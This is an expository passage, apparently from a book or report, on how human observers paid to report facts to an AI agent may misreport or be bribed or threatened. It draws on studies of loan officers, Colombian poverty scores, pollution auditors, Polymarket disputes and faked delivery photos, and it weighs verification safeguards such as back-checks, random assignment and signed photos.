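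Paying loan officers for volume can damage a bank's information even if nobody alters a number. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) examined a 2005 trial at one of the largest American banks. About half of the small-business loan officers in the bank's New England division went from a fixed salary to 80% of that salary plus a bonus for making more loans, lending larger amounts and deciding faster. The bank selected officers for the new pay scheme according to which of two old personnel computer systems held their records. The selection wasn't truly random, but the two groups had looked alike the year before.

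The bank hoped that the officers would find new customers, but the number and quality of applications hardly changed. Instead, the officers granted 31% more loans, and the average loan was 15% larger. They approved more than the customer had asked for in 17% of cases, compared with about 3% among the other officers. Defaults rose by 1.2 percentage points from a base of 4.3%. The bank ended the trial early in 2006.

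Unlike the officers in the European study, these officers helped make the decision, so the case is weaker evidence about people who only observe. But they also reported a risk rating from 1 to 10 for each customer, based partly on an interview. Under the new pay, the average rating was no worse than before, but the ratings no longer predicted who would default, so their likelihood ratio had moved towards 1. Only about one loan in twenty went bad, so the study can't show that the ratings had become worthless, but they had clearly lost much of their value.

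A statistical model of default that Agarwal and Ben-David fitted to the 2004 loans also failed for the officers on volume pay, but only on unusually large loans. Their new pay had led them to make more of these loans, which were rare in the data used to fit the model, and to overlook bad impressions that the model had never included. They had not entered false data.

### A poverty score with a published formula

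In the 1990s Colombia began giving each poor family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on a door-to-door survey of things such as housing, schooling and income. In towns, a score of 47 or less entitled a family to subsidised health insurance. Local governments ran the interviews and processed the answers, and their mayors wanted votes for themselves or their parties. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analysed the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003.

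At first, few people understood how the score worked, and many thought that the interview itself would get them the benefit. The number of interviews rose around elections, which was opportunistic but did not falsify anything. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to local officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more families scored just below 47 than just above it.

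Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and most matched the recorded scores, so whoever cheated had mainly changed the answers rather than the score. In one municipality, officials recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. The researchers found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, 97% of whom scored below the threshold.

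The economy doesn't explain the cliff. Camacho and Conover applied the same formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had nothing to gain from a low score, and the scores formed a smooth curve. The cliff was also larger where mayoral elections were closer, as we would expect if officials were trading benefits for votes.

By a rough estimate, officials changed the scores of three million people, at a cost equal to 7% of the health and social security budget. Some of those people may have been in real need, since the cutoff of 47 was arbitrary, but the officials had no obvious reason to choose the neediest.

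### Doctors and the liver waiting list

Observers can also misreport for reasons that have little to do with money. A transplant doctor may exaggerate a dying patient's illness to get them an organ ahead of a stranger on the same list.

Until a reform in 2002, American patients moved up the waiting list for livers if they were in intensive care. Jason Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, found that transplant centres put fewer of these patients in intensive care after the reform, and that the drop was largest where several centres competed for the same livers. Patients did no worse afterwards, which suggests that some of them had not needed intensive care.

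The reform based priority on a score calculated from three blood measurements, which are harder to exaggerate. Germany later adopted the same kind of score. In 2012 investigators found that staff at the university hospital in Göttingen had recorded kidney dialysis for patients who hadn't received it. The score rises with creatinine, a substance that builds up when the kidneys fail, and the formula sets creatinine to its maximum of 4 for anyone who has had dialysis twice in a week. A patient with a bilirubin of 3, a clotting value of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.2 scores 17. A false record of dialysis raises that score to 28 and moves the patient ahead of many who are sicker.

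A court acquitted the surgeon at the centre of the case in 2015, partly because German law did not criminalise this kind of falsification at the time. The number of organ donors in Germany fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013. Other causes may have contributed, but the scandal probably discouraged people from donating.

### Why a good score goes bad

A score is usually fitted to past records, in which people had little reason to shape their answers. It captures a correlation, such as that customers who report small debts tend to repay. Once a decision depends on the answer, people with large debts start to report small ones, and the correlation weakens. This is a form of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control.

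Reports are distorted most when the decision is close. At the European bank, officers made few extra tries for customers whose first rating had passed comfortably, because they had nothing to gain. An auditor who checked all applications would therefore find mostly honest data and might conclude that the system was sound. The auditor would learn more from the cases just past the cut-off.

Refitting the score to newer data doesn't repair it. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have small debts and default 8% of the time, and half have large debts and default 12% of the time. The bank makes money if fewer than 9% default, so it lends only to the first half. Then loan officers start falsely recording small debts for three in five of the second half. Of all applicants with small debts on record, 9.5% will now default. A bank that refits its score will estimate that rate correctly and stop lending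 to any of them, including those who really do have small debts and were profitable to lend to.

### Possible remedies and their costs

The Colombian government first responded with a new survey in 2003, which had different questions and a formula that it did not publish. Keeping the formula secret makes it harder to aim for the threshold, but it also prevents a family from checking whether its score is right. Secrecy also does little to help if people can keep trying different answers, as a loan officer can when the software shows within minutes whether €10,000 is low enough.

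A later version of the Colombian score checks answers against other records. The IDB, a development bank for Latin America, describes this version as the one in force. The digital-rights group Karisma counts 34 public and private databases in this exchange of records. Checking makes lies harder to get away with, but poor families lose privacy, and a mistake in any of the databases could count against them.

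Logging every try is much cheaper. The European bank already had such a log, in a risk-management system that its staff had rarely used. A simple rule could have flagged any application in which the debts halved within a few minutes. But the log was informative partly because most loan officers didn't know about it. Those who did could work out the figures on paper first. Berg and colleagues' results suggest that experienced officers already needed fewer tries to get the rating they wanted, so a log would mostly catch beginners. Punishing retries also discourages officers from correcting real mistakes.

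A second person can review the report. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) found in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* that loan officers inflated their clients' ratings when a colleague had to approve them, and that the colleagues expected this and partly reversed it. As in the caretaker's exchange with the agent, each side adjusts for what it expects the other to do. An honest officer's clients will therefore get worse ratings than they deserve unless the officer inflates them too.

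Changing how observers are paid addresses their motive to misreport. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, paid experienced Indian loan officers to assess real applications under different pay schemes. Officers who earned money for each approval approved more loans of lower quality. Those who earned money for good loans and lost it for bad ones examined applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions. But when their payment came three months later, they put in no more effort than officers paid per approval.

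That is a serious problem for banks, because a loan can take a year or more to go bad. An agent that sends trucks learns within the hour whether the bay was clear, so it could pay for accuracy almost at once. But if a false report of "blocked" keeps the truck away, nobody finds out that the bay was clear, and the agent has no outcome to base the payment on.

Adding a quality condition to volume pay may not be enough to prevent inflated reports. The American bank denied officers the bonus if reviewers found fault with more than 5% of their approvals, and defaults still rose. A flat salary removes the incentive to inflate reports, but it also removes one incentive to put effort into them.

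A principal can also make the cut-off more gradual. At the European bank, the average fee for a successful application was about 20 times what an officer gained from improving a rating by one notch, so nearly all of the temptation to inflate ratings was at the cut-off. If the loan amount rose gradually with the rating, a small lie would gain little, but every officer would have a small reason to inflate every rating.

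### What an agent that asks questions could change

The bank's software, the Colombian formula and the liver score were fixed rules, not AI agents, and they accepted whatever people entered. When the customer's debts fell from €23,000 to €10,000, the software recalculated the rating. An AI agent could ask which debt was gone and request the statement that proved it. This would make lying harder, because the observer would have to invent a story that agreed with the documents. An agent could also ask for details before revealing what it was deciding, or put the same question to someone with the opposite interest.

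Questions can help even if every answer is equally easy to give and nobody can check it. *The Art of Conversation* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) showed that a biased expert can convey more in a back-and-forth exchange than in a single message. The exchange can leave the expert unsure how the decision-maker will respond to an exaggeration, so exaggerating is risky.

However, follow-up questions also give information away. A loan officer who is asked "Are you sure about the debts?" learns which figure to change. When an agent explains why it turned down a request, the observer may learn how to word the next one, much as Colombian officials learned from the pamphlet. If thousands of observers deal with copies of the same agent, one who finds a story that works can share it with the rest. No field study as large as the one by Berg and colleagues has tested whether AI agents gain more from asking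 than they give away.

An agent can also track each observer's record and trust the accurate ones more. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) examines a weakness of this approach: someone whose interests are opposed to the listener's may tell the truth for a long time to earn trust, then exploit that trust with one lie that benefits them. If a shop employee has been right about the milk delivery two hundred times, the agent has learned that the employee is observant and punctual, but little about whether they will answer honestly when asked if the shop needs more staff.

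## What happens when someone else profits from a false report?

Someone with a stake in a decision can put pressure on an observer who has none. Suppose an AI agent automatically pays a roofer the $20,000 it owes once an observer, who earns $50 for the visit, confirms that the repair is finished. If the roofer has stopped halfway, a false confirmation is worth up to $20,000 to the roofer, or 400 times the observer's fee.

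The observer is an obvious target for anyone who knows that their answer alone automatically releases the payment. If a manager also had to approve the bill, the roofer would have to deceive or bribe two people, and the manager might ask why the scaffolding was still up.

### Paying the watcher to keep quiet

Economists call a secret deal between the watcher and the watched collusion. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analysed it in a model that appeared as a journal article in 1986. A principal hires a worker and a supervisor. The job may be easy or hard, and the worker knows which. The supervisor sometimes finds proof, which they can hide but not forge. Suppose that a worker who passes off an easy job as a hard one earns an extra $100. The argument then runs like this:

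1. Proof that the job is easy would cost the worker $100, so the worker will pay the supervisor up to $100 to hide it.
2. The principal can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor at least $100 for the proof.
3. That reward uses up what the principal saves by learning the truth. The principal could recover it by lowering the supervisor's regular wage, but Tirole's supervisor dislikes an uncertain income and wants compensation for it.
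4. The principal may therefore also change the terms of the job, so that a worker gains less by pretending.

Tirole concludes that such deals can considerably reduce both how hard supervisors look and how much they pass on.

In the roofing example, the agent would have to offer $20,000 to any observer who proved that the roof was unfinished. For that much money, an observer might photograph a different, unfinished roof. Tirole's model excludes this possibility by assuming that the supervisor can't forge evidence.

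A roofer could also pay the observer not to go at all. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility to Tirole's model. They found that the principal can ignore it if watching is cheap and likely to find something. Otherwise it is hard to deal with, because the principal can't tell an observer who was paid to stay at home from one who is lazy.

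### The chance of detection times the penalty

Most principals threaten a penalty for lying instead of paying a large reward for the truth. An observer who cares only about money will then stay honest if the chance of being caught times the penalty exceeds the bribe. Gary Becker and George Stigler made a similar argument about corrupt officials in 1974.

Detection usually requires a back-check, which is a second, independent observation of the same thing, made to test the first. If a back-check always exposes a false report, the sums are:

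| Share of reports back-checked | Bribe that tempts an observer with $500 to lose | Bribe that tempts an observer with $5,000 to lose | Penalty needed to outweigh a $20,000 bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | over $25 | over $250 | over $400,000 |
| 20% | over $100 | over $1,000 | over $100,000 |
| 100% | over $500 | over $5,000 | over $20,000 |

Someone who works through an app may have little to lose beyond the account and a few hundred dollars of future earnings. Losing those is too small a penalty to protect a $20,000 payment, even if the principal checks every report. Once the possible bribe exceeds everything the observer could lose, no amount of checking afterwards will deter a purely selfish observer, so protection has to grow with the stakes.

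Requiring several observers to agree helps, because the roofer has to divide the bribe among them. If each has $5,000 to lose and the principal checks half of the reports, each will refuse anything below $2,500, so nine observers can protect $20,000. But nine visits cost $450, and any one of the nine could block an honest roofer's payment and demand money to release it.

Many people would turn down a bribe even if nobody could find out. The formula describes an observer who may not be typical but whom a principal should prepare for.

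Threats also change the calculation, because they take few resources to make and the observer has to add the harm they fear to the value of any bribe. A principal could respond by raising the penalty for false reports, but a frightened observer would then face punishment whether they lied or told the truth.

### A war reporter and a $900,000 bet

On 10 March 2026, during the war between Iran and Israel, a missile exploded in a forest about 500 metres from homes in Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported on the paper's live blog that the missile had hit an open area and injured nobody. His article *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes what happened next.

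On Polymarket, a website for betting on real events, people had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the bet's rules, a missile that Israel intercepted did not count, even if its debris landed in Israel and did damage. So "yes" would win if a warhead had hit the forest, and "no" would win if only fragments had.

Fabian's post could make people who had bet "no" lose. According to The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), the Israeli army's daily report mentioned no missile strikes, and under the rules "no" would win if nobody could confirm one within 48 hours.

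The pressure on Fabian built up over six days:

1. That evening, someone emailed him politely, claiming that only an interceptor fragment had fallen and asking for a correction. A second person made the same request the next day, then repeated it with growing urgency.
2. Somebody circulated a forged screenshot in which Fabian appeared to promise the correction.
3. A journalist at another outlet passed on the request for an acquaintance. The acquaintance turned out to have money on the bet and offered the journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian.
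4. Just after midnight on Sunday 15 March, a man calling himself Haim began sending threats. He wrote that Fabian was about to cost him and others $900,000, and that they would spend at least as much to "finish" him. He described where Fabian lived and mentioned his parents and siblings, but also offered him money to change the story.
5. That afternoon Haim wrote, "You have 90 minutes left to update the lie." Fabian went to the police.

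Fabian told The Washington Post that he had considered giving in, since the detail hardly mattered to anyone else. He decided against it because the bettors would have come back with more demands once they knew they could make money this way. He then published the whole story. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities.

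Fabian's reasoning was sound for someone who will go on reporting for years, but it is weaker for a gig worker who answers one question and never hears from the requester again. Fabian also had an editor, a newspaper where he could expose the threats, and some standing with the police.

Most of the money was bet after he had filed his report. The Post calculated that about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March, and that people bet another $7 million in the following days while they argued over the result. (Fabian gives a total of more than $14 million, perhaps because he counted the bets differently.) A principal that matches its safeguards to the stakes could likewise find them too weak, because it knows what it will pay on a report but not how much strangers may later bet on the answer.

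The bet also depended on whether the explosion came from a warhead, which Fabian had little reason to investigate. He was confident that it did, because of the size of the blast and because the army had told him so, but he said he wouldn't usually follow up such a question after a minor explosion. An agent that takes its facts from reports written for other readers will often rely on details that the writer had little reason to check, even when nobody is threatening the writer.

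### A thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

A month later, the suspected target was a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport owned by the national forecaster, Météo-France. Polymarket used readings from this sensor alone to settle its bets on the highest daily temperature in Paris.

On 6 April, after an afternoon at about 18°C, the sensor's reading jumped to 22°C at around seven in the evening and then dropped back. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that one user won $14,000 by betting on 22°C. Another source puts the winnings at almost €30,000.

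It happened again on 15 April. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the day's temperature had peaked at 18.8°C and begun to fall when the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes and the humidity dropped sharply. One trader had bet $119 that the day's high would be above 18°C and made a $21,398 profit. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) adds that this bet was 20 times the trader's usual size, that no other station in the area recorded the spike, and that the trader later deleted the account.

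People on internet forums speculated that someone had used a hairdryer or a lighter. After its technicians inspected the station, Météo-France filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. Paris prosecutors specialising in cybercrime opened an investigation on 4 May and assigned it to a national police office. In July, ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator, still said only that someone may have hacked the sensors. The regulator had just ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, partly because some of its bets appeared to be rigged. Investigators do not seem to have announced an arrest or a confirmed cause.

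The suspicion of fraud is strong because two sudden evening spikes at one station, both matched by winning bets, would be a remarkable coincidence. But the timing of the bets doesn't show who touched the sensor, or how.

Members of Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, flagged the first spike the same evening. Polymarket kept using the sensor to settle bets, and the second spike came nine days later. On 19 April, it switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, Le Bourget. According to Mealha's *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win*, Polymarket neither cancelled the bets nor refunded the losers.

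In the bribe formula, the chance of detection was high but the penalty was close to zero, at least in the short run. The winners were anonymous and kept their money. Moving to Le Bourget doesn't change that, because payouts still depend on one thermometer.

### What a person can do that a thermometer can't

Bettors could bribe or frighten Fabian, unlike a thermometer, but he could also refuse, explain the basis for his report and warn others that someone was trying to change it. The sensor may well have measured the air around it correctly, but its reading could not show that somebody was standing next to it with a source of heat.

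It is also much easier to pressure a person from far away than to tamper with a thermometer. Anyone with a phone could threaten Fabian from another country, and the bettors could keep trying for days. Someone has to go to the airport to heat a thermometer, although a hacker might be able to change its readings remotely.

Tampering with the sensor, however, left better evidence than changing the article would have. The sensor recorded temperature and humidity minute by minute, and meteorologists could compare its readings with those from other stations. If Fabian had quietly changed "missile" to "fragments", readers would have seen an ordinary correction.

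In both cases, a false report would also have misled people with no part in the betting. Fabian's readers would have read a wrong account of an attack. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the airport's weather data for take-offs and landings, and the meteorologist Ruben Hallali told Insurance Journal that mistakes in it can be dangerous.

Neither case involved an AI agent. Polymarket's rules named a single sensor to settle the Paris bets, and Polymarket left the missile dispute to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency. An agent that pays a roofer based on an observer's report has the same weakness as these bets. It can't check the facts itself, and someone who stands to gain from the payment can reach the observer.

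### Auditors who depended on the factories they audited

Fabian was honest even though it meant a frightening week, and a principal can't count on every observer to do the same. An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat is the best evidence that better rules can make honest reporting normal.

Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution risked losing a customer.

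Some safeguards already existed, but they did not change who paid the auditors. J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty policies, notes that an audit team could do no more than 15 audits a year and that the regulator could in principle withdraw an inaccurate auditor's certificate. Auditors also could not work as consultants for the factories they audited.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system for two years with 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 factories under the old rules and chose 233 at random for four changes:

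1. A random draw assigned each factory an auditor, whom it had to accept.
2. The auditor received a flat fee from a common pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Independent technical agencies back-checked a random sample of each auditor's readings.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

The level of the fee mattered because auditors under the old system shirked as well as misreported. Some had probably never taken the readings they reported.

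### How the researchers detected false reports

The back-checkers went to a factory soon after the auditor and measured the same pollutants with the same technology and procedures. J-PAL lists six measures of water pollution and three air pollutants, including sulphur dioxide and fine particles.

A factory's emissions change from day to day, so a single difference between an auditor's reading and the back-check doesn't prove that the auditor lied. But an honest auditor's readings should be too high about as often as too low. Under the old rules, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, while the back-checks were typically higher and much more spread out.

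Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but back-checks put the true figure at 59%. A clean report was therefore weak evidence that a factory was within the limit. If auditors never accused a factory that was within the limit, they must have passed 52 of every 59 that were over it, or 88%. A clean report then had a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.88, or about 1.14, and raised the chance that a factory was within the limit from 41% to only 44%. If auditors sometimes accused factories that were within the limit, their reports were even less informative.

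### Effects on the reports and on the pollution

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully about the factories in the new one, so the improvement can't be due only to honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. The most likely reason is that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a factory, for extreme violations. Once an auditor might report such a violation truthfully, cleaning up was safer for the factory.

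Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so we can't tell from the trial how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little if factories had still paid the auditors, and back-checks might have been enough by themselves. The accuracy bonus came a year later, but it was introduced for every factory in the new system at once, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that changed that year.

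The trial also lasted only two years, and factories might eventually find ways to bribe auditors they hadn't chosen, especially if the same few kept returning. Still, the regulator found the results good enough to adopt random assignment in 2015. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, adds that the researchers presented their evidence to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

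### What software can copy

An AI agent can assign observers at random with a few lines of code. An open listing on a site like RentAHuman instead lets people choose which jobs to apply for. If an agent wants to know whether a shop address is real, the owner of a fake shop can apply to check it. A random draw among people nearby would usually prevent this, but not in a village with only one registered worker. It also can't stop someone whose work is being checked, such as a roofer, from offering the observer cash on arrival.

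Payment from a common pool is often the default, because the principal, not the roofer, pays the observer. This becomes a problem when the report is about the principal. Waymo commissioned the audit of its own remote-assistance operation, so the audited company was also the customer, as in Gujarat's old system. The audit may still be accurate, but the Gujarat experiment is a good reason to prefer auditors chosen and paid by someone else.

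Back-checks cost more than a random draw. If a visit costs $50, repeating one visit in five adds an average of $10 to each report. An agent can spend that money better by checking nearly all reports that release large sums and few that release small ones. It should also keep each observer from knowing who else will visit.

Sentinel tasks can't replace back-checks when someone else profits from a false report. An observer whom a roofer has paid to lie about one roof will still answer every planted question correctly, so the principal has to have that roof checked again. This works for a roof, which stays the same for a while, but not for a van in a loading bay, which may leave before anyone can check.

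Software can calculate an accuracy bonus from the back-checks, as long as it averages over many reports. Bonuses or fines based on single reports would punish observers for changes between the two visits.

An agent can also delay payment, which the Gujarat trial did not need to test. A roofer can wait a few days for $20,000 more easily than a principal can recover it. Infoclimat's members flagged the first Paris spike within hours, so even a one-day delay would have given Polymarket time to investigate before paying anyone.

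### What needs an independent institution

In Gujarat, the back-checkers could enter a factory and sample its chimney because the regulator backed them. A stranger hired by an agent through an app has no such right, and the factory can turn them away. The back-checkers also have to be people the factory can't influence, or it will bribe them as well as the observers. An agent that chooses both from the same small group of local workers can't be sure of that, even if it chooses them at random.

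Someone also has to act against the people who offer bribes and make threats. An agent can close an observer's account, but it can't trace an anonymous caller or protect an observer's family. Fabian needed the police, and the Paris case needed a weather service willing to file a complaint and prosecutors with the power to investigate it.

Observers also need protection from the agent's mistakes. A truthful report can differ from a back-check because the weather changed or because the second observer made a mistake. If the agent automatically closes the first observer's account, an honest person loses their income and has nobody to appeal to. The principal could hire someone to hear appeals, but that person would depend on the principal for their pay, much as Gujarat's auditors once depended on the factories they audited.

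## Can a photo or a location record prove what happened?

Sending a second person to check a report costs about as much as sending the first. It is cheaper to require the first observer to supply evidence, such as a photograph of a finished roof or a phone's location record.

Photos can work well as proof. In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) studied small village schools in Rajasthan, India, where a charity gave teachers cameras that stamped each picture with the date and time. A pupil photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of each day, and the teacher's pay depended on the number of days with valid pictures. On unannounced visits, 21% of these teachers were absent, compared with 42% at schools without cameras.

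The pay rule was partly responsible. But the pictures also had to show enough pupils, twice a day and at least five hours apart, so turning up was easier than faking them. Image generators have since made many kinds of picture very easy to fake.

### What the listings ask for

YeckehZaare's audit of RentAHuman shows how much evidence requesters now demand. Two people independently read every listing from May 2026 for 13 requirements, and a third settled their disagreements. The results for the 779 tasks were:

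| Requirement | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 450 | 57.8% |
| Action in the physical world | 378 | 48.5% |
| Photo | 289 | 37.1% |
| Something that identifies the worker | 241 | 30.9% |
| Link | 231 | 29.7% |
| Video | 207 | 26.6% |
| Use of an outside account, such as a social media profile | 190 | 24.4% |
| Screenshot | 158 | 20.3% |
| Work, availability or evidence on several occasions | 151 | 19.4% |
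| Public post | 123 | 15.8% |
| Proof of location | 83 | 10.7% |
| Purchase, receipt or account balance | 80 | 10.3% |
| Phone call or text | 43 | 5.5% |

Requesters asked for identity almost three times as often as for location. Knowing who the worker is lets a requester hold them responsible, but doesn't show that they went anywhere. At most 22% of the tasks that called for physical action also asked for proof of location.

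The counts overstate how often requesters asked for proof, because the coders didn't separate evidence that a job was done from the job itself. They counted a task to photograph a shopfront as asking for a photo, even though the photo is what the requester is buying. The audit also covers only what listings requested, not what workers sent or whether anyone checked it.

YeckehZaare also chose weights to combine the requirements into a score from 0 to 5, but no workers have tested those weights. The 438 tasks (56.2%) that scored 4 or 5 had 154 different combinations of requirements, so a worker would learn more from a task's list of requirements than from its score.

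Tasks with an agent or bot label didn't clearly score higher than those with a human label, but more of them asked for at least one of three things (physical action, proof of location or repeated checks), 75.0% against 55.3%. YeckehZaare rightly calls this difference a hypothesis. The three requirements were chosen after seeing the data, so the difference could easily be luck. Leaving out research fieldwork also weakens the result so much that chance could explain it. When YeckehZaare removed the requester name with the most agent-labelled tasks, the share of agent-labelled tasks with repeated checks fell from 39% to 8%, below the share for human-labelled ones.

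The three-part measure is also less informative about surveillance than it seems. All 54 agent-labelled tasks that met it involved physical action, so the other two requirements added nothing to that group's figure. Proof of location was rarer in agent-labelled tasks, at 3% against 12%.

### A poke bowl in Austin

In late December 2025, Byrne Hobart, a writer in Austin, Texas, ordered a poke bowl through the delivery company DoorDash. The driver accepted the order, immediately marked it as delivered and submitted an AI-generated picture of the food at Hobart's front door. *DoorDash bans driver for using AI-generated delivery photo* (Çelebi, 2026) quotes the X post in which Hobart reported this. The Takeout's *DoorDash AI Delivery Scam Gets One Driver Banned In Texas* reports that DoorDash confirmed the story and permanently removed the driver's account.

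Accounts differ on how convincing the fake delivery photo was. Small (2026), in *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery*, says it looked nothing like the real door. According to The Takeout, the leaded glass, tiles and doormat roughly matched, but the flat light and airbrushed finish showed it was fake. If those details did match, the driver may still not have needed to visit, because DoorDash drivers can see photos from earlier deliveries to the same address.

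DoorDash's app normally accepts only photos taken in the app. Hobart guessed that the culprit had used a stolen account on a jailbroken phone, which is one with the manufacturer's restrictions removed. DoorDash hasn't confirmed that. If Hobart is right, requiring proof of identity would have led to the account's real owner, another victim.

The fraud failed because the customer knew what their door looked like and was waiting for the food. In effect, every DoorDash customer checks the driver's report for free. An agent that hires someone to photograph a shop in another city usually has no one at the scene who would notice a false photo and complain.

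Fraudsters can also fake deliveries without photos. Associated Press' *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million* (2025) reports a guilty plea in a scheme that made DoorDash pay for deliveries that never occurred. According to prosecutors, the group used an employee's login to assign orders to drivers' accounts it controlled, marked the orders as delivered, then reset them and collected payment again. Better photos would not have prevented this, because the group was changing the company's own records.

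### Old pictures and false locations

India's rural jobs programme used photographs on a much larger scale. Twice a day, supervisors had to upload pictures of the workers through an app, with the time and location attached. In July 2025 the Ministry of Rural Development listed the ways people were cheating. Some uploaded irrelevant pictures, some photographed an old photograph instead of the work site, and some used one group of workers for several attendance lists. The ministry told village councils to check every picture from then on.

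An irrelevant picture is accepted only if nobody looks at it. An AI agent could cheaply look at every picture and compare it with earlier ones to find copies. A photograph of an old photograph is harder to detect, because the file is new and its recorded time and location are correct.

Locations are also easy to fake. A delivery app gets the phone's location from the operating system, and other software can supply a false one. *Delivery Drivers Are Using Grey Market Apps to Make Their Jobs Suck Less* (Rida Qadri, 2021) describes drivers in Jakarta who used such software. Some did so to receive orders from a crowded pick-up point without waiting there, so a false location doesn't always mean the work wasn't done.

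Even a genuine location record proves little by itself. It can place a phone near a building, sometimes with an error of tens of metres among tall buildings, but it can't show that the phone's owner went down to the basement and read a gauge there.

### An instruction nobody could have guessed

An agent can rule out old pictures by asking for something unpredictable. When the observer arrives at the roof, the agent might tell them to write 4719 on a piece of paper, hold it next to the chimney, and send the picture within 90 seconds.

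Nobody knew the number beforehand, so the final picture must have been made after the instruction. But an observer at home can now use an image editor to add a sheet of paper to an old photograph in well under 90 seconds. A video of a movement, such as walking from the chimney to the gutter and lifting a loose tile, is harder to fake because every frame has to fit the others. That advantage will probably shrink as video generators improve.

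The instruction also doesn't confirm that this is the right roof. To confirm that, the agent needs to see a feature it already knows from another source, such as the pattern of windows in a satellite or street picture. An honest observer with a poor connection will also miss some short deadlines.

### A signature from the camera

Some cameras and phones can sign a picture as they take it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. It works roughly like this:

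1. The device keeps a secret key in protected hardware.
2. When someone takes a picture, the device computes a short code from the image and from details such as the time. Changing even one pixel would change the code.
3. It signs the code with the secret key and attaches the signature to the file.
4. Anyone can use a matching public key to check that the signature came from such a device and that the file is unchanged.
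5. Editing software can add its own signed record of what it altered.

A valid signature is good evidence that a file hasn't changed since the device signed it, but not that the scene was real. If someone points a signing camera at a generated image on a screen, the camera will still produce a valid signature, just as the Indian app attached a correct time to photographs of photographs.

The device can also make mistakes. In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack found that a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure feature could be used to make the camera sign an image it hadn't taken. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates. A missing signature is even weaker evidence, because most honest people own devices that don't sign photos, and many apps strip the signature when they compress a picture.

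### Using the phone's movement

Motion data can help detect when someone has filmed a screen instead of a real scene. When someone films while walking, the phone's sensors record each turn and step, and the image should shift to match. Near objects should also move across the frame faster than distant ones. Objects shown on a flat screen move together, unless the screen is playing a video that fits the phone's movement.

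These checks are much weaker on a jailbroken phone, which may supply false readings from every sensor. Apps can use the phone's protected hardware to check that nobody has modified the operating system. That stops many cheats but also shuts out some honest people with old or unusual phones.

Checks that rely on the same phone can fail together, so their error rates can't be multiplied like those of the two independent observers at the loading bay. Suppose that photo, location and motion checks each let through one false report in ten. If they failed independently, only one in a thousand would pass all three. But if one cheat in ten has a modified phone that defeats every check, one false report in ten will get through. A second person with a different phone therefore adds more protection than a fourth sensor on the same phone.

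### Filming the whole job

Continuous video from a worn camera leaves the observer less choice about what to show than a photograph does, because it records the route to the building, the door number and the gauge without a break. An observer would have to stage or generate the whole visit to fake it.

Fishing boats provide some of the best evidence on continuous video, although their cameras are fixed to the vessel. Australian fishing crews record their catch in logbooks, which regulators use to manage stocks. From 2015 the government required cameras on some boats, and analysts compared a sample of the footage with the logbooks. Emery, Noriega and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in Logbook Reporting by Commercial Fishers*, found that crews in the tuna and billfish fishery reported more discarded fish and more encounters with protected wildlife after the cameras were introduced. They had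 most likely left some out before. The cameras weren't randomly assigned, though, so the study can't rule out that the catch itself changed.

A worn camera would be less reliable than one bolted to a mast, because the wearer can turn away, cover the lens or blame a flat battery. The principal therefore has to decide how to treat gaps in the recording. Dishonest observers will exploit gaps if there is no penalty, but withholding the fee for every gap will also penalise honest observers whose batteries fail.

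Video also records people who never agreed to it. A technician's camera will pick up colleagues' conversations, and a courier's will film the inside of customers' homes. That is a lot of intrusion for a $10 question about a gauge. A short clip showing the technician walking up to the gauge and then the dial would often be enough.

### Can anyone spot a generated picture?

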